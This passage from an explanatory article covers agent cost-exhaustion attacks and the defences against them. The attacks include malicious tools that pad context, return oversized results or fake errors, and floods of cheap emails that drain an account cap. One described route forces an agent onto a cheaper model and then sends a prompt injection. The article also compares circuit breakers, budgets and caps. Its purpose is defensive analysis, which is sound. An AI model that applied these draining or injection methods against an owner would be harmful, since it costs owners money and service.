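Forcepoint's demonstration has a similar limitation. According to SC Media, a protected version of its research agent stopped after one call and a simulated $0.02, compared with 500 calls and $10 without protection. The protected version had a call budget, a limit on how many levels of subtopics it could follow, and a circuit breaker, which is software that ends a run when the number of new tasks grows abnormally. But an agent that stops after one call has hardly begun its research. The test shows how early a circuit breaker can act, but an owner would also need to know how often it interrupts a legitimate search that turns up many related topics.

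### Letting verified progress release more money

The limit on rounds of tool use caused far more trouble in longer tasks. At the moderate setting, it interrupted all 60 legitimate workflows of eight to twelve steps that Zhang and colleagues tried. They then made the limit depend on whether the session's history was also growing abnormally. This removed all 60 interruptions, and the four checks together still stopped the 41 recorded attacks.

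However, the change may have weakened the defence against slow attacks. Four of the seven constructed sequences were designed to grow slowly so that they would reach the original, fixed limit. Under the new rule, similar attacks would probably continue until they reached the cost cap.

A fixed cost cap also interrupts long tasks, so Zhang and colleagues made part of the budget conditional on progress. The agent started with a limit of $0.10, which the host raised to $0.13 and then $0.16 as the agent reached milestones that the host could verify. Claims of progress by the model or a tool did not raise the limit. The researchers compared this with a fixed $0.10 cap on 24 legitimate workflows, using Mistral Small 4 and switching off the other three checks.

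| | Fixed cap | Progress releases more |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 13 of 24 | 22 of 24 |
| Tasks interrupted by the cap | 9 | 0 |
| Average cost | $0.099 | $0.113 |

This is a large improvement for about a cent and a half per task, but the agents in the second column could also spend up to 60% more. Zhang and colleagues didn't test a flat cap of $0.16, which might have let just as many tasks finish. The milestones matter more during an attack, because a flat cap would let every attacker use up the full $0.16. With milestones, an agent that a malicious tool keeps busy without real progress is limited to about $0.10.

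Caching also affected the comparison. Agents completed four of 12 tasks when the fixed-cap version ran first, before the provider had cached the shared text, and nine of 12 when it ran second. A cap in dollars is therefore stricter when the agent's cache has expired, even if the work is identical.

Progress was easy to verify in this experiment because the host had the correct answers in advance. Most owners don't have correct answers for the emails their agents handle. They could count each answered email as a completed task, but then answering a flood of polite emails would count as progress, and each answer would release more money for the next one.

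### Keeping, deleting or compressing old results

Software can also lower the cost of each call by removing old tool results from the history. As described earlier, agents could still solve most tasks that depended on those results when they were compressed, but very few when they were deleted.

In the deletion test, the host replaced each old result with a short note of its source. In the compression test, the host used fixed rules to keep the main facts. This compression needed no model call, so it didn't add to the bill, and a malicious tool could not make a model write a longer summary.

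On the tasks that needed old results, keeping everything cost more than compressing, by 29% with one provider and 33% with the other. The sums were tiny, typically less than $0.0002 per session, because the sessions were short and the models cheap. Compressing could save much more when an expensive model works for hours.

The test tasks were also well suited to compression, because each step produced one record that the agent would need later. Fixed rules can shorten such records fairly safely, but they would have more difficulty with an email thread in which a client mentions a change of address halfway through a paragraph about something else.

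Compression makes each call cheaper but doesn't limit how many calls the agent makes. A tool could still run up a bill by keeping the agent busy with short results, so Zhang and colleagues combine compression with the four checks.

### Reserving money before the call

If several agents share a budget, software that records the cost after each call can overspend by more than the cost of one call. Suppose two agents both find $0.10 remaining and each start an $0.08 call. Either call would fit within the budget, but together they cost $0.16.

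Khan (2026), in *Token Budgets*, found this kind of race in 11 of the cases he collected from public reports about agent software. In his reproduction, parallel agents that shared a budget without coordinating their access to it overspent in all 30 runs. They overspent in none of the 30 runs where the software made each agent wait its turn to update the counter. A four-line counter in ordinary Python was enough for a single agent.

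The remedy is to reserve the maximum cost of a call before making it, then return the unused amount. Khan's default method reserved four to six times the actual cost, because software can't know in advance how much the model will write. If each call costs $0.05 but reserves $0.25, a $1 budget supports only four calls at once instead of 20. A more accurate method reserved close to the actual cost but added about one to two seconds to each call.

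Sharing the total across several machines causes delays too. Microsoft describes a system for controlling agents' costs in which a strict check reads the shared total over the network before every call. The default check is faster because it uses a local copy and corrects the shared total just after the call, but parallel agents can then spend money that other agents have already spent.

Reservations also fail if the provider bills for more output than the software allowed. Khan reports that this happens with some reasoning models, because the limit on output length doesn't cover their hidden reasoning. For these models, the owner also needs to use the provider's setting for limiting reasoning.

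### One budget for each subtask

*Bounded Autonomy* (Chen, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) builds a complete defence around reservations. Before a run, the host divides the task into fixed subtasks. The agent can plan freely within a subtask but can't create new ones. The host opens the next subtask only after confirming in the business's own records, such as an order database, that the previous one is complete.

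Each subtask receives a token budget once. The host estimates how many tokens such work needs from harmless runs, using a high estimate so that most legitimate tasks will fit. It compares this with the maximum size of the subtask's first model call and adds 2% to the larger number:

**subtask budget = 1.02 × the larger of (estimated need, maximum first call)**

An agent doesn't get a new budget when it retries, replans or restarts. All model and tool calls pass through a gateway, which reserves tokens before each model call and returns any unused tokens afterwards. If a subtask runs out of budget or gets stuck in a loop, the host stops it and may try to resume from the last verified point. The host allows at most three of these attempts per run, and they draw on a separate reserve of 10% of the run's tokens.

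Chen, Lyu and colleagues tested the system on 127 simulated tasks, mostly customer service for airlines, shops, banks and phone companies. The comparison agent followed the same subtasks without the budgets or the gateway. The table gives average results with Qwen3.8-Flash, using the strongest version of each attack.

| Attack | Tokens without the defence | Tokens with the defence | Change in tasks completed |
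|---|---|---|---|
| None | 179,400 | 179,800 | None |
| Padding that stays in the context | 274,700 | 212,800 | 14 points fewer |
| One oversized tool result | 912,800 | About 211,000 | 3 points fewer |
| Repeated false errors | 218,300 | 207,200 | 5 points more |

The defence added almost no overhead when there was no attack. It saved the most against the oversized tool result, which contained 512 kilobytes of repeated text. But a simple limit on the length of tool results could have achieved much of that saving. OpenClaw's 64,000-character limit on opened files would have removed about 88% of the text if applied here. Since the comparison agent had no such limit, the experiment doesn't show how much the full system adds to simpler measures.

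A firm budget can stop an agent from finishing its tasks. Under the padding attack, the defence saved 22.5% of the tokens, but the share of completed tasks fell from 57% to 43%. With a second model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the defence also saved tokens in every attack, but the protected agent completed fewer tasks than the unprotected one when the padding or the false errors were strongest.

The results would have been much worse without the reserve for recovery. Averaged over all strengths of each attack, agents that stopped permanently when a budget ran out completed 21% to 31% of their tasks. Agents that could recover completed 55% to 64% and used less than 40% of the reserve. So an owner who sets tight budgets should also provide a limited way to resume interrupted work, because otherwise an attacker can make the agent fail by exhausting one small budget.

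This defence works only if the host, its records and the gateway are secure from the attacker, and the agent has no other way to reach a model. The provider also has to count tokens correctly and enforce the output limit, but Khan found that some providers don't do this for hidden reasoning. The business also needs reliable records that show when a subtask is finished.

A company that handles thousands of similar refund requests could meet these conditions and supply the harmless example runs that the system needs for each type of work and each model. A personal assistant receives too many different requests for its owner to define all the subtasks in advance.

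### A thousand cheap sessions

Limits on a single run do very little against a flood of sessions. If a stranger starts a thousand sessions that cost $0.09 each, every session stays below a $0.10 cap, and the owner pays $90. The other three checks don't stop the flood either, because each session can have a short context, normal growth and few tool calls.

The weekend of polite emails fits this pattern, because an ordinary request on Claude Sonnet 4.6 costs about $0.048 with the caching that Dong and colleagues measured, less than half the cap. The overall token limit in *Bounded Autonomy* has the same gap, since it applies to one run and each new email would start another.

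A cap on the whole account closes the gap. Zhang and colleagues recommend limits at several levels: the provider caps the account, the operator divides that amount among applications, and users set lower limits for individual tasks. Operators and users can lower the limits they are given but can't raise them.

But an account-wide cap also lets a stranger switch the agent off by sending enough emails to use up the cap. The number needed is the cap divided by the cost of one email. The table assumes that each email costs the owner $0.187, the uncached price on Claude Sonnet 4.6, and that one arrives every ten seconds.

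| Daily cap | Emails needed to reach it | Time until the agent stops |
|---|---|---|
| $5 | 27 | 4.5 minutes |
| $20 | 107 | 18 minutes |
| $100 | 535 | 1.5 hours |
| $500 | 2,674 | 7.4 hours |

An attacker could write even the 2,674 emails in the last row with Claude Haiku 5.5 for only about eleven cents. With caching, the attacker would need roughly four times as many emails in each row, which still isn't expensive.

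A higher spending cap makes it harder for an attacker to shut the agent down, but it also raises the bill the owner could face. The right cap is the amount at which the owner would rather have the agent stop than keep paying. For a hobbyist whose agent sorts newsletters, a $5 cap is plenty, because a day without the agent does no harm. A landlord whose agent passes on reports of burst pipes might reasonably accept a $500 cap, since one missed report could cost far more.

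### Reserving part of the budget

The owner can make an outage less harmful by dividing the budget. Suppose the landlord splits a $20 daily budget into $10 for the landlord's own requests, $4 for urgent repairs and $6 for everyone else. A flood of emails from strangers would use up the $6 after about 32 emails, but the landlord could still make about 53 ordinary requests.

The reserve can leave messages unanswered even on quiet days. If 40 prospective tenants write, the agent answers 32 and ignores eight, although most of the landlord's $10 may remain unspent. The software could release that money in the evening, when the landlord is unlikely to need it. A flood of messages could then use it up too, but the landlord would lose little that late in the day.

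Deciding what counts as urgent is harder. If the software looks for words about leaks or fire, an attacker can use those words. It would be safer to reserve the $4 for messages from current tenants' phone numbers and addresses. A tenant who reports a leak from a neighbour's phone would then have to compete with the attacker's messages for the rest of the budget, so the landlord should also publish an emergency number that doesn't depend on the agent.

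Releasing the budget in portions through the day can also shorten an outage. If the software releases the strangers' $6 in four portions of $1.50, one every six hours, a flood that uses up one portion blocks new enquiries for at most six hours. Each portion covers only about eight emails, though, so a busy morning of genuine enquiries could also use one up. The attacker can also send another flood after each release.

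Forcepoint recommends a hard spending cap for each API key, so the landlord could enforce separate budgets by using one key for private requests and another for incoming mail. This protects each budget, but if the provider also limits requests per minute for the whole account, a flood of requests on one key can still delay work on the other.

Companies are beginning to offer this kind of division for payments that agents make. Help Net Security's *Cloudflare gives AI agents wallets with built-in spending controls* (2026) describes a planned service in which an owner's main account funds a separate wallet for each agent. An agent that reaches its limit can ask the owner for more money. These wallets pay for outside services such as data and tools, so they wouldn't limit spending on an agent's own model calls unless the agent bought those calls through the wallet. Also, if an agent asks for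 more money on a Saturday night, nobody may see the request until Monday.

When money runs low, an agent can switch to a cheaper model and keep working. Microsoft's system can make this switch before it halts a run. At the *Clawdrain* prices, the strangers' $6 would cover about 750 requests on DeepSeek V4 Flash, compared with 32 on Claude Sonnet 4.6. But if the cheaper model is also easier to manipulate, an attacker could flood the agent to force the switch and then send a prompt injection. An owner who uses this option should therefore reduce the agent's permissions when the model changes.

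When even the cheaper model is too expensive, ordinary software can leave new mail unread in a folder and send the owner a short alert. Nobody gets an immediate answer, but the messages are kept, and the owner can decide which ones are worth paying to process.

### How common are these limits?

Khan's catalogue contains 63 confirmed cases from 2023 to 2026 in which agents overran their budgets, across 21 agent frameworks. It also lists 28 gaps in budget control that maintainers acknowledged and 14 requests for new controls. The same weakness has appeared in many independently developed programs, and it usually needs no attacker to trigger it. Khan searched for reports of trouble on GitHub, a site where developers share code, so his counts can't be used to estimate how many agents lack a cap.

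Zhang and colleagues searched the code of 3,830 public repositories for MCP tool servers and the software that connects them to agents, collected through March 2026. Only 71, or 1.9%, contained any visible sign of a limit on context size, request rate, tool calls or spending. Of these, 67 had one kind of limit, four had two or three, and none had all four. The researchers checked 20 positive and 20 negative results by hand and found no errors.

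Spending limits work best in the host, the software that runs the agent. A tool server has no record of the agent's total bill, and a malicious server would not enforce a cap. The survey covered tool servers and connections, so its low figure is less alarming than it looks. Even if all 3,830 repositories had included a cap, an owner would still need one in the host.
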